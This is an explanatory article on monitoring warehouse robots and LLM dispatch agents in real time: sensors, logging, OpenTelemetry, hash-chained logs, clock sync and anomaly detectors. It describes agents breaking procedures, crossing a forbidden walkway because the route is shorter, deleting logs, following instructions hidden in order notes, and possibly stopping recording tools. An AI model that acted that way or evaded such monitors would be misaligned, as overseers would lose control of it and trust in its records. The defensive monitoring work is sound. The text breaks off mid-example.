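# Monitoring robots and software agents in real time: combining sensors and logs to detect abnormal behaviour

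## What is monitored, and what counts as an anomaly

Real-time monitoring of robots and software agents means recording what a machine or program does while it runs, comparing the record with a description of normal behaviour, and raising an alarm early enough for someone to intervene. The practice is older than modern AI. Banks look for fraud in card payments, network operators look for intruders in traffic, and engineers look for faults in spacecraft. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, traces the statistical study of outliers to the 19th century. Monitoring programs that choose their own actions, and sometimes control machines, is newer.

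A physical agent is a machine, such as a robot, drone or vehicle, whose actions software chooses and motors carry out. It leaves readings: camera images, forces, motor currents, positions. A software agent is a program, here usually one built on a language model, that acts through commands, messages and tool calls (requests to run some function, such as a database query). It leaves a trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent received, wrote and did in one session. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a trace as

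*T* = {*I*, (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*r*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ)}

where *I* is the instruction and each step holds a written thought *r*, an action *a* and the observation *o* that comes back. Each kind of signal, whether video, force or tool calls, is a modality.

Software agents increasingly direct robots. Automated warehouses already have a coordination layer that assigns tasks to robots and plans their collision-free paths, as *Late Autumn* (2026) describes. In that work, a language model only edits the planner's code, and an engineer has to understand and trust a change before it reaches the robots. Other designs give the model a more direct role in controlling the robots. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), the model writes subtasks for some robots and leaves the rest to a protocol that runs without further prompting. *LLM-Enabled UAV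 Dispatch* (2026), a survey of drone fleets, has a central model summarise the fleet's state, retrieve rules, compare assignments and explain the choice to a human operator.

When a language model directs robots, its errors can lead to physical movement. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 23–29% of a language model's dispatches remained unsafe even when the model could look up what the robots were able to do. In a robot simulator, all eight injected faults passed from the planner to the robots when nothing checked them, and six produced movement. A fixed-rule program that checked every dispatch before execution refused all eight. Eight simulated faults are too few to estimate a rate for real sites, but they show a weakness of monitoring only the motors, which can't reveal a bad command until the machine has begun to move.

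### A warehouse as the running example

A detector is a method that turns signals into an anomaly score, a number that rises as behaviour looks less normal. In a hypothetical warehouse, 40 mobile robots carry totes between storage aisles and packing stations for 16 hours a day. A detector that scores each robot 10 times a second produces 576,000 scores per robot per day, or about 23 million for the fleet.

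A dispatch agent built on a language model runs 10,000 sessions a day. In a typical session, it reads a batch of orders, queries the stock database and sends commands to a few robots. In five of the 10,000 sessions, or one in 2,000, the agent does something a competent supervisor would have stopped. When bad sessions are this rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms (alarms on behaviour that needed no intervention).

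### From record to action

Robot 12, for example, is halfway down an aisle with a loaded tote. Its onboard computer records timestamped readings of wheel current, speed and position. The monitor, which is the whole system from recording to response, compares these readings with a baseline, the description of normal behaviour. Here the baseline is the current the wheel drew on earlier trips with a similar load. It drew 4 to 6 amps on those trips and draws 9 on this one, so the anomaly score is high. The score exceeds the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A shift supervisor reviews the alarm alongside the camera image and finds packing film wound round the axle. She sends the robot to a bay, where a technician cuts the film away.

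Most of the difficulty is in comparing behaviour with what is normal. Chandola and colleagues point out that nobody can list every normal behaviour in advance and that the border between normal and abnormal is blurred. Normal behaviour also changes. A December rush or a new shelving plan can make last month's baseline permanently wrong, which is called drift. And when a person is behind the abnormal behaviour, they have a reason to make it look normal.

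Some detectors give only a label, normal or anomalous, instead of a score. A score is more useful to an operator, who can then adjust the threshold. The detector that Liu and colleagues built gives a label and the number of the step where the trouble began. It reads the trace so far at a fixed interval of steps. If the label is normal, the agent carries on. Otherwise the system interrupts the run, restores the state before the faulty step and lets the agent try again. Restoring an earlier state is useful for a half-finished database job, but it helps much less when a tote has already fallen off a robot or an email has already been sent.

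### Single values, contexts and groups

In their survey, Chandola and colleagues divide anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones. A point anomaly is a single value that is unusual compared with all the others. If no tote in the warehouse may weigh more than 20 kilograms and a robot's load sensor reads 60, that reading is a point anomaly. Most research has focused on this type, although Chandola and colleagues conclude that in most applications the interesting anomalies are more complex.

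A contextual anomaly is a value that is abnormal only in certain circumstances. For example, standing still for four minutes is normal for a robot at a charging dock but suggests a breakdown in the middle of an aisle. Chandola and colleagues separate the attributes that define the context, such as time and place, from those that describe the behaviour, such as speed or amount. Their example is a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 at Christmas, so a weekly bill of $1,000 is odd in July but not in December. Similarly, a software agent's query to the customer address table is expected in a session that prints shipping labels but looks strange in one that schedules battery charging. The monitor's designer has to choose the context beforehand and record it, since nobody can tell the charging robot from the broken one using a log of speeds without positions.

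A collective anomaly is a combination of items that is abnormal even though each item may look ordinary on its own. The survey gives the example of a buffer overflow, followed by a remote login and then a file transfer. Together these events fit a typical attack, though each also occurs innocently elsewhere. In the warehouse, the dispatch agent might read the customer list, compress a file and open a connection to an outside server, all in one session. It does each of these things every day, but in different sessions. Loops are also collective anomalies. A command that sends a robot to bay 4 is plausible, and so is the command that calls it back, but six repetitions of the pair are abnormal.

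The group can also consist of machines. Suppose all 40 robots in a fleet slow down by 3% in the same minute. Each stays inside its own normal range, so 40 separate detectors would raise no alarm. Only a detector that monitors the whole fleet can pick up the common cause, perhaps a failing wireless link.

The boundaries between these types are not firm. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) notes that some authors use "contextual" for short runs of neighbouring points and others for points that recur with the seasons. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) adds that contextual and collective anomalies are occasionally merged, because both depend on what happens around them in time. Two detectors tested on "contextual anomalies" may therefore have been tested on different kinds of anomaly.

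### Anomaly, failure and violation

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the baseline, and it may be harmless. Failure is a different idea, with a definition from 2004, when Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, described it as the event in which delivered service deviates from correct service. A violation is an act that breaks a rule. The three often arrive together, which makes it tempting to treat them as one thing, but each can occur without the others:

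- A spilled pallet blocks the main aisle and the dispatch agent sends robots round by a passage they have never used. The passage is open to robots and the totes arrive on time. This is an anomaly and nothing else.
- Robot 31 loses its position at the same worn patch of floor twice a day and delivers a tote late. It did so throughout the weeks that went into the baseline, so its behaviour scores as normal. The service fails, and no rule is broken.
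- The dispatch agent routes robots across a walkway that is closed to them while people are picking. It has done this for months because the route is shorter. Deliveries are punctual, the baseline is full of such crossings, and every one of them is forbidden.

A monitor that relies on anomaly scores alone handles the walkway case worst, because more data makes the forbidden act look more normal. An explicit check of routes against the list of closed areas would catch it on the first day. Catching the late tote similarly requires a check on deliveries.

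Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a service meets its specification but the specification describes the job badly. For example, if the specification doesn't say that frozen goods need a cold dock, a dispatch agent that follows it may leave them at a warm one.

The chain from fault to error to failure explains why anomaly detection is still worth having. A fault (a wrong entry in the floor map) can cause an error (a robot's wrong estimate of its position), which can lead to a failure (a tote at the wrong station). Many errors never cause a failure, because the robot passes a floor marker and corrects its estimate. An alarm on the error can therefore come before any harm, but some alarms will be about errors the robot would have corrected anyway.

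*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three language models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 27–78% contained at least one breach of procedure. I would not apply those percentages to a warehouse, because the count includes ignored preferences and unanswered questions as well as broken policies, and the judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. The researchers did check 131 cases by hand, and they found faults in the benchmark too. Even if the true share is well below 27%, a monitor that checks only for failed tasks will miss many violations.

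Definitions of an anomaly also differ. Liu and colleagues count a failed task as an anomaly, along with wasted steps and continuing after the job is finished or has become impossible. Under their definition the late tote is an anomaly, however familiar it is. A buyer cannot use a detection rate measured that way to judge how well the detector would find departures from a baseline.

### How fast is real time?

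"Real time" has no fixed length. The harm sets the deadline, and the monitor meets it only if

detection delay + review time + response time < time until the harm

where detection delay is the time from the start of the abnormal event to the alarm.

If a robot is travelling at 2 metres a second and a person steps out half a metre ahead, contact is 250 milliseconds away, and braking takes up part of that time. A detector that produces 10 scores a second gives only two scores, perhaps three, before contact, and the robot covers 20 centimetres between one score and the next. That is too little time for human review or a round trip to a language model. Collision protection therefore has to be on the robot, in a scanner wired to the brakes that reacts within milliseconds.

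The harm from a data leak grows with time instead of arriving all at once. If a dispatch session starts copying 200,000 customer records to an outside server at 50 a second, the whole list takes a little over an hour. Stopping the session after two minutes limits the loss to 6,000 records, or 3%. That is still bad, but each minute saved reduces the loss, and a person may have time to review the activity. A wheel bearing that wears out over a month leaves days to respond.

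A detector can be much faster than the alternative and still be too slow for real-time use. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) presents a small detector for agent traces that is over 17 times faster than using a language model as judge, and calls it suitable for real-time use on that basis. If the judge took five seconds, the small detector would take about 0.3 seconds. Both would be fast enough for the leak but too slow to prevent the collision. The delay also depends on the interval between checks. A detector that reads the trace every five steps can let four more actions through after the bad one, however fast it runs.

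When a software agent directs a robot, it can be easier to stop a dangerous movement in time by checking the command, which exists as text before the robot moves. A check at that point can refuse the command, as the fixed-rule program in *Physical Agentic AI* did.

### What NIST found in 2026

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), an overview of monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) started from 23 papers and a draft list of categories. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for federal staff, for invited outside experts and for a larger consortium, and expanded the reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. This process produced six categories of monitoring, set out here with a warehouse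 case for each.

| Category | What it asks | Warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Totes reaching the right station |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Slow replies from the dispatch agent, missing logs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether supervisors can follow the agent's reasons for a route |
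| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | An instruction hidden in a customer's order note |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and other directives? | Robots on a closed walkway |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Injuries and jobs across all of a company's sites |

Real-time anomaly detection can help with most of these, but hardly with the last, whose effects may take years to appear. NIST's definition of monitoring is correspondingly broad and covers any measurement after release, continuous or not. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

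One gap that Rao and colleagues list is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor, asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreed limits on deviation that would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been detected. These are near-verbatim notes from people who came to talk about monitoring, so they show what practitioners felt was missing in spring 2025, but not how common each complaint is. The literature review closed in June 2025, before the trace detectors of 2026 appeared, though a new detector is far from being an agreed standard. Rao and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that useful methods may already exist in research "simply framed differently". That seems right to me for the warehouse, because much of what its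 builder needs comes from fault detection in machines and intrusion detection in networks, and was never labelled AI monitoring.

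## Recording the signals and lining them up in time

A detector can compare only recorded signals. If robot 12 had logged only its position, the data would have shown no sign of the packing film round its axle until the robot slowed down.

### Sensors on a physical agent

The rates below are typical of commercial equipment. Products vary a lot, so a builder should check the data sheet.

| Sensor | Typical readings per second | Faults it reveals | Faults it misses |
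|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 15–60 images | Spills, dropped totes, blocked aisles, people in the way | Anything dark, hidden or blurred; weight and force |
| Depth camera or laser scanner | 10–90 images or scans | Wrong distances, a tote that sticks out | Clear film, glass, glossy or very black surfaces; for a flat scanner, anything above or below its beam |
| Force and torque sensor | 100–1,000 or more | Collisions, a jammed lift, a slipping grip | Anything that involves no contact at the sensor |
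| Joint or wheel position | 100–1,000 | A joint that lags behind its command, a stuck lift | A wheel that turns without gripping the floor |
| Motor current | 100–1,000 in most logs | Friction, overload, jams | The cause of the extra load; faults that don't change the load |
| Microphone | 16,000–48,000 | Worn bearings, grinding, breakage | Silent faults, and quiet ones in a noisy hall |
| Position estimate | 1–10 by satellite, 10–50 indoors | Wrong routes, drift off the path | Its own errors, if nothing independent measures position |

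The sampling rate limits what a log can contain. A signal sampled *f* times a second can represent only vibrations slower than *f*/2, and faster ones are either lost or recorded as slower ones. Suppose a robot's drive motor turns 48 times a second, and one of its bearings has nine balls and a crack in the outer ring. By a common rule of thumb, the balls hit the crack about 0.4 × 9 × 48 ≈ 173 times a second. A log of the motor's current with 300 readings a second is too slow to represent these impacts. A log with 1,000 readings a second is fast enough, as is a microphone, though the impacts may still be too faint to detect.

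It helps to list the faults first, then choose sensors so that each fault changes at least one recorded signal. When a wheel spins on a wet patch, for example, the wheel counter registers forward motion, but a laser scanner shows that the robot's distance from the shelves isn't changing. The record should also include context such as load, battery charge, floor zone, slope and software version.

Sensors also fail, sometimes in ways that make conditions look normal. A frozen camera can deliver the same picture of an empty aisle 30 times a second. Recording a frame counter and the sensor's own temperature and error codes takes almost no storage and lets the monitor distinguish this failure from an aisle that is actually empty.

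### What a software agent should log

A software agent leaves only the records its builders arrange for. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They compare the 16 that deal mainly with logging by where the logging happens, what is logged and how the data reaches the log.

One log can tie together everything that happened in a session, another can record each request to the model or a tool, and a third can record what passes between agents or between an agent and another system. In the warehouse, these would record the session that handled a batch of orders, the stock query inside it, and the message that handed a task to the robots' traffic planner.

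Wang and colleagues found the patchiest coverage in communication. Logs need to record who handed what to whom, as well as what each side did. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one way to do this. When a planning agent passes work to a coding agent, the logging layer writes one entry for sending and one for receiving, each labelled with the phase of work and the agent responsible. If the receiving entry is missing, the message probably got lost on the way.

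For the content of the log, Wang and colleagues use five headings.

| Content | Warehouse entry | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Session 4,118, dispatch agent, robots 12 and 31 assigned | Which steps belong together |
| Inputs and results | The stock query and the rows it returned | Whether the agent acted on wrong data |
| Runtime figures | Start time, duration, tokens used, cost | Whether the agent was looping or slow |
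| Reasoning | "Aisle 7 is blocked, so use the north passage" | What reason the agent gave for a choice |
| Permissions | Read access to stock, none to customer addresses | Whether an action was allowed at that moment |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that providers use to measure and bill a model's work.) Most of the systems in the survey record inputs, results and runtime figures, which software can copy as they pass. Fewer record reasoning or permissions. An analyst can try to reconstruct a missing reason afterwards, but the result is a guess. Permissions are harder to reconstruct because they change. If the warehouse withdraws the agent's access to addresses on Tuesday, the log won't show whether a query on Monday was legitimate unless the permission was stored with it.

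Written reasoning also deserves some caution. It is text the model produced, and the real cause of the action may lie elsewhere.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace an agent's conclusions back to their evidence, similarly finds few log formats that combine reasoning, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes in outside systems. Changes in outside systems are easy to forget, but without them a log may show only that the agent asked to reserve 20 units and received the reply "OK", while the stock database records a reservation of 200.

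### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Shared field names would let one detector read logs from several suppliers. The main attempt at this comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats and tools many companies use to record what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, one timed step, and spans that share an identifier form a trace. A short dispatch session might look like this:

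```
invoke_agent dispatch              6.2 s
├── chat (model call)              2.1 s
├── execute_tool query_stock       0.3 s
├── chat (model call)              2.9 s
└── execute_tool send_robot        0.1 s
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, and the tokens used. Both model fields are worth keeping because the two models can differ, and an agent's normal behaviour can change suddenly if a supplier swaps the model without notice.

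These conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them into their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there as of 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article on the site of the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on tracking the costs of agents, still gives their status as "Development", which means names and structures may change.

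Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry convention renamed the field for the model's provider and replaced one event per message with combined fields for the whole chat history, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), by the database company Greptime. Older logging libraries keep the old format unless someone switches them over. Two services in the same warehouse can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a detector that reads only the new name finds an empty field. A builder can reduce this problem by storing the convention's version with each trace and translating old names in one place before any detector reads the data.

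Matching names don't guarantee matching content either. One library may count a retried tool call as one step and another as two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the conventions don't require enough information to reconstruct an application's state. Designs that return a run to the state before its faulty step, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, therefore need their own snapshots.

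### Inside the agent or at its boundary

Builders can collect these records from inside or outside the agent's program. Inside the program, a wrapper around each function records its inputs and outputs. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a framework of this kind that attaches when the agent starts, so nobody has to rewrite the agent's code. Wang and colleagues report that it records method arguments, return values and any reasoning the agent puts into words. Most of the systems in their survey collect records from inside the program because the context is available there.

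The alternative is to intercept traffic at a boundary the agent has to cross. This can be the network, the operating system, or a gateway, which is a separate program that every tool call passes through. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced the first stable version of its tool for intercepting traffic at the operating system. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenTelemetry, it can capture calls to several commercial models and tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. None of this requires changing the application.

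The tool's stated limits are that it runs only on Linux, needs root access or similar privileges, and can't recover details that never appear at the points it observes. For example, it might record that the dispatch agent sent a request to the stock database at 14:02, but not which order the agent was working on.

Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine an internal record with an external one. The combination seems worth the effort in a warehouse because the two kinds of record fail for different reasons.

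### A record the agent can't reach

At least one record should be stored where the agent cannot write to it, edit it or delete it. An agent that can run commands on its own server can usually also change files there. Without intending to deceive anyone, it might delete old logs to free space on a full disk, or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in an order note. A crash can also leave events unrecorded, because logging code inside the agent's process stops when the process stops.

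Without an independent record, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent did nothing, its action was lost from the log, or somebody removed the entry. OpenTelemetry similarly noted in November 2026 that an empty dashboard for ordinary software can mean a quiet system or one that has stopped reporting. Suppose the dispatch agent's log shows one command to robot 31 and the gateway's log shows two. A supervisor with both logs knows within minutes that something is wrong. If only the agent's log is available, robot 31 appears to have moved for no reason, and a technician starts looking for a fault in its motors.

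An agent may be able to interfere with a recording tool that runs outside its process. OpenTelemetry describes its eBPF tool as running out of process, which protects it from crashes in the application, but an agent with administrator rights on the same machine can stop the tool. It is safer to record through a gateway that runs on a different machine, under an account the agent has no password for, and writes to storage where entries can be added but not changed.

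Hash chaining makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Each log entry *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint that also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Anyone who alters entry 500 has to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change. If another machine stores the latest fingerprint and the number of entries every minute, the recomputed chain won't match the stored fingerprints. The stored records also reveal whether someone has cut off the last hour of the log. Hash chaining can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it, so an independent record of the tool calls is still necessary.

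The independent record can be small. For each command that leaves the agent, the time, agent, tool, arguments, result and permission would fit in a few hundred bytes. For the robots, a site camera or floor sensor can provide a position that no onboard software controls. These records lack the agent's context, so the agent's internal log is still useful for explaining what went wrong.

### Getting the clocks to agree

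When several machines keep records, the monitor has to put them on one timeline. Ordinary quartz clocks drift too fast to keep the records aligned for long. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, so a robot's clock synchronised at the start of a shift is 200 milliseconds off in under three hours.

That is enough to create a fault that doesn't exist. Robot 12 drives down an aisle at 1.5 metres a second. A ceiling camera with a correct clock locates it at the 30-metre mark at 10:00:20.000. The robot's clock runs 200 milliseconds ahead, so the reading that it labels 10:00:20.000 actually dates from 10:00:19.800, when the robot was at 29.70 metres. The monitor pairs the two readings because their labels match, and finds a gap of

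1.5 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.30 m

If the monitor allows 0.15 metres, it raises an alarm that robot 12 has lost its position, even though the robot's navigation is working correctly. Recalibrating the sensors won't stop the alarm from recurring, because they aren't causing it.

Speed separates the two explanations. A clock error produces a gap that grows with speed and disappears when the robot stands still, while a genuine position error stays. Over a trip with varying speeds, the monitor can fit

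gap = *b* + *v* × Δ*t*

where *v* is speed along the aisle, Δ*t* is the clock error and *b* is the real position error. Gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 metres at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres a second give Δ*t* = 0.2 seconds and *b* = 0. At one constant speed the fit can't tell them apart, so the test needs some braking or acceleration.

The usual cure is to let the machines correct their clocks over the network, all day. In the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the robot notes its own time *t*₁ when it sends a request. The server notes its time *t*₂ on receipt and *t*₃ on replying, and the robot notes *t*₄ when the answer arrives. The server's lead over the robot is then

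θ = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

Suppose the robot's clock is 200 milliseconds ahead of the server's, each trip takes 5 milliseconds and the server takes 1 millisecond to reply. The robot sends at 1,000 on its own clock, the server receives at 805 and replies at 806 on its clock, and the answer arrives at 1,011 on the robot's clock. The formula gives (−195 − 205)/2 = −200, the correct offset. But if a congested wireless link lengthens the outward trip to 45 milliseconds, the result is −180. The error equals half the difference between the two trip times, so busy Wi-Fi limits how closely the clocks can agree.

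How closely the clocks must match depends on the robot's speed and the error that can be tolerated. To keep the false gap under 3 centimetres at 1.5 metres a second, they must match within 20 milliseconds, which NTP can usually achieve on a quiet local network. The Precision Time Protocol, which uses timestamps from the network hardware, can get below a microsecond over cable. It is worth using inside a robot whose scanner and camera readings must line up during a fast turn. Corrections should speed the clock up or slow it down gradually, because a clock that jumps back by 200 milliseconds can make events seem to end before they begin.

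### Lining up the readings

With accurate clocks, the monitor can put readings in the right order for the detector. Each reading needs two times: the event time, when the sensor took it, and the arrival time, when the monitor received it. Suppose Robot 12 passes through a wireless dead spot for eight seconds, stores its readings, and sends them all at once when it reconnects. If the monitor orders them by arrival time, the robot appears to stand still and then jump 12 metres, even though the event times show it driving normally. Arrival time is still worth storing because a growing lag between the two times points to a network problem, and an arrival time earlier than the event time proves that a clock is wrong.

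The next step, resampling, puts signals with different rates on a common grid, here 10 steps a second. The method depends on the signal:

- For smooth values such as position, the monitor can interpolate between neighbours, at the price of waiting for the next reading.
- For values with short spikes, it should keep the maximum as well as the average. If nine current readings are 5 amps and the tenth is 30, the average is 7.5 and looks like mild friction. The maximum shows the jolt.
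- A state, such as "loaded" or "docked", holds until the next change.
- Tool calls and other events get counted. Half a tool call means nothing.

Detectors then usually read a window, a stretch of recent data, instead of a single step. A two-second window that moves forward by a tenth of a second gives 10 overlapping windows a second, each with 20 steps. The window's length is a compromise between detecting changes quickly and avoiding false alarms. Suppose the wheel current jumps from 5 to 10 amps, and the alarm goes off when the average over the window passes 7. A two-second window would take 0.8 seconds to raise the alarm. A half-second window would take 0.2 seconds but would also react more to bumps in the floor. For the dispatch agent, a window counted in steps or covering the whole session often makes more sense than one in seconds, since a slow model reply makes a step take longer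 without changing the agent's behaviour.

Some data will arrive after its time window has closed, so the monitor needs a set waiting time. If 99% of readings arrive within 150 milliseconds and 99.9% within two seconds, waiting for 99.9% of them delays every alarm by two seconds. The monitor can instead calculate a first score after 150 milliseconds and correct it when the late readings arrive. Collision protection can't tolerate either delay, which is another reason to keep it on the robot.

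The monitor should mark gaps in the data and store the age of the last real reading. If the software fills gaps in a motor-current log with zeros, a robot with a loose connector looks like one at rest, and if it repeats the last value, a robot that has stopped reporting looks steady. It also helps if each machine sends a short "still here" message every second, even when it has no new data, because a detector can then include missed messages in its anomaly score.

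### One identifier from command to motion

Each command has to carry an identifier, because timestamps alone can't show which command caused which motion. For example, the dispatch agent orders robot 12 to bay 4 at 14:02:10, but the robot is finishing another job and sets off at 14:02:49. With 10,000 sessions spread over 16 hours, about seven other sessions begin in those 39 seconds, and some of them also send robots to bay 4.

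Software services already have a standard for this, W3C Trace Context. It adds a traceparent header to each request, with one identifier for the whole trace and another for the step that made the call. Every service that receives the header copies the trace identifier into its own records and passes it on. If one service fails to do so, the trace breaks. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents for IT operations in which each agent writes its own log. Following one request therefore means joining several logs by hand, and the paper names passing on a trace identifier as the more direct solution. Tool calls through MCP used to have the same problem. Greptime explains that the agent produced one trace and the tool server another, with nothing to connect them, until the conventions set out how both sides should pass the identifier.

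Some handovers don't involve a network request, so there is no header to carry the identifier. For example, the dispatch agent may run a script that starts another program. Each program can instead pass the identifier to the next through environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from the one that started it. In September 2026, OpenTelemetry asked users to help stabilise this method.

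Builders generally have to make the last link, from software to machine, themselves. The command message needs one field for the trace identifier and another for the command's own number. The robot logs both when it accepts the command, when it starts moving and when it finishes. The 100 current readings a second don't need the identifier, because the start and finish times show which ones belong to the command. If the network delivers the command twice, the repeated command number shows that the second message is a duplicate, not a new decision. A movement with no identifier came from somewhere else, perhaps a technician with a hand controller. These links let a monitor compare what the agent ordered with what the robot did.

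### Storage and delay

Video takes up most of the storage. One compressed camera stream at 4 megabits a second fills 28.8 gigabytes in a 16-hour day, so 40 robots with one camera each produce about 1.15 terabytes. Twenty numeric signals per robot, each recorded 100 times a second at 8 bytes a reading, add about 37 gigabytes a day across the fleet. The 10,000 agent sessions add 2 gigabytes, at a high estimate of 200 kilobytes each.

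There is therefore little reason to save money on the dispatch agent's traces, since keeping all of them costs less than one robot's camera. Many software teams keep only a random sample, which is sensible for measuring average speed. But the warehouse has only five bad sessions a day, so a 10% sample would contain one of them every other day on average.

Each robot can hold the last few minutes of video in memory and save the minute around each alarm. At 100 alarms a day, this takes 3 gigabytes of storage a day. However, no video is saved of incidents that don't trigger an alarm, which are the ones that show where the monitor fails. If the robot also saves some minutes chosen at random, the builder can use them for baselines and tests, and occasionally to see what the alarms missed.

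Recording can also slow the agent down. The delay is smallest when the program copies each record to a queue and a separate process analyses it later. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the company's detector analyses logs and traces outside the agent's workflow and adds no execution delay, though this is the seller's own claim. With this design, the analysis may finish only after the agent has acted. A gateway that must approve commands before they go out adds its full checking time to each one. In a six-second session, a ten-millisecond check is hardly noticeable, but a second language model that takes three seconds to judge each command would cause a noticeable delay.

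Queues fill up when the network fails, so the builder has to decide beforehand how the system will handle a full queue. Dropping some current readings is acceptable. Holding each robot command until the independent record has accepted it is safer than sending it unrecorded, but commands to stop a robot must be exempt from this rule. During an outage, the warehouse then loses some throughput, but its robots never move on unrecorded orders.

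### Filmed workers and logged users

A system that monitors warehouse robots also records people all day. Robot cameras film pickers, microphones pick up conversations, and position logs show who stood still beside which shelf. The dispatch agent's traces contain customers' names and addresses, and perhaps a supervisor's angry remarks. A company could easily use these records to rank its workers, and workers who expect this have a reason to avoid the robots or cover a camera.

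By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record the text of messages. According to Greptime, the program can instead put the text on the span, where anyone with access to the traces can read it, or put it in separate storage with its own access rules and keep only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend separate storage for sensitive data or large volumes. Not recording the text at all protects people best, but some detectors don't work without it. Google Cloud's detector, for example, requires customers to capture prompts and responses.

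*Observability and Fault Injection* offers the option of storing a fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text, which is a partial solution. Matching fingerprints show that two records concern the same prompt without revealing it, but a detector can't search a fingerprint for a hidden instruction. Anyone can also recover a short text such as a postcode by fingerprinting every possible postcode and looking for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this recovery, as long as the key stays secret.

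The best way to protect privacy in sensor data is usually for the robot itself to discard the personal details. A bearing-fault detector needs only the loudness in a few frequency bands, averaged over periods long enough that speech can't be reconstructed. A blocked-aisle detector may work with depth images, or with video in which the robot has already blurred the faces. Colleagues can still recognise someone with a blurred face by her jacket and shift, so the warehouse also needs to delete footage quickly, log who viewed which footage, and have a written rule on whether managers may use it to judge performance.

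Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the companies that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. These duties haven't started yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

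Whether the duty applies to the warehouse depends on what its software decides about people. A dispatch agent that only chooses robots and aisles is probably outside the employment category. The system falls into that category if the agent also assigns tasks to packers based on their individual behaviour, or if the company uses the monitor to evaluate them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies to footage and logs that identify people, whatever the dispatch agent decides.

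## Detecting anomalies in physical devices

Detectors for machines differ mainly in where their baseline comes from. Some compare each sensor reading with a motion model's forecast, and others compare it with a neural network's reconstruction of that reading. If a neural network steers the robot, the baseline can also come from signals inside that network. A model trained on huge numbers of images and texts can judge a camera image without any baseline from the site.

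| Family | Data needed | Time per score | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction residuals | Minutes to hours of normal driving, plus a motion model | Far below a millisecond | A slope or load that the model leaves out | A sensor error that grows slowly |
| Reconstruction | Hundreds of normal runs or more | Usually milliseconds | Rare but harmless behaviour | A fault that was present in the training data |
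| Monitors for learned policies | Dozens to thousands of runs, sometimes with failures | Under a millisecond to over a second | New surroundings | A confident mistake |
| Vision-language models | None, or some labelled video | 20 milliseconds to 15 seconds | An odd scene that doesn't matter | A wrong force that no camera shows |

### Comparing a reading with a forecast

A motion model predicts the next reading from the robot's current state and its latest command. For robot 12, it might predict the wheel current from the speed, the load and the slope of the floor. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. Even a good model leaves small residuals, so the detector has to judge each one against its usual size. For several readings at once, it computes

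*d*² = *r*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *r*

where *r* is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds how much each residual usually varies and how strongly they vary together. If the residuals are unrelated, the formula simply divides each one by its standard deviation (its typical size), squares the results and adds them up.

When normal residuals follow a bell curve, *d*² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per reading. The builder can then calculate the threshold from the false-alarm rate she wants, as *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains. For three readings, 99% of normal scores fall below 11.34. Suppose robot 12 produces these values:

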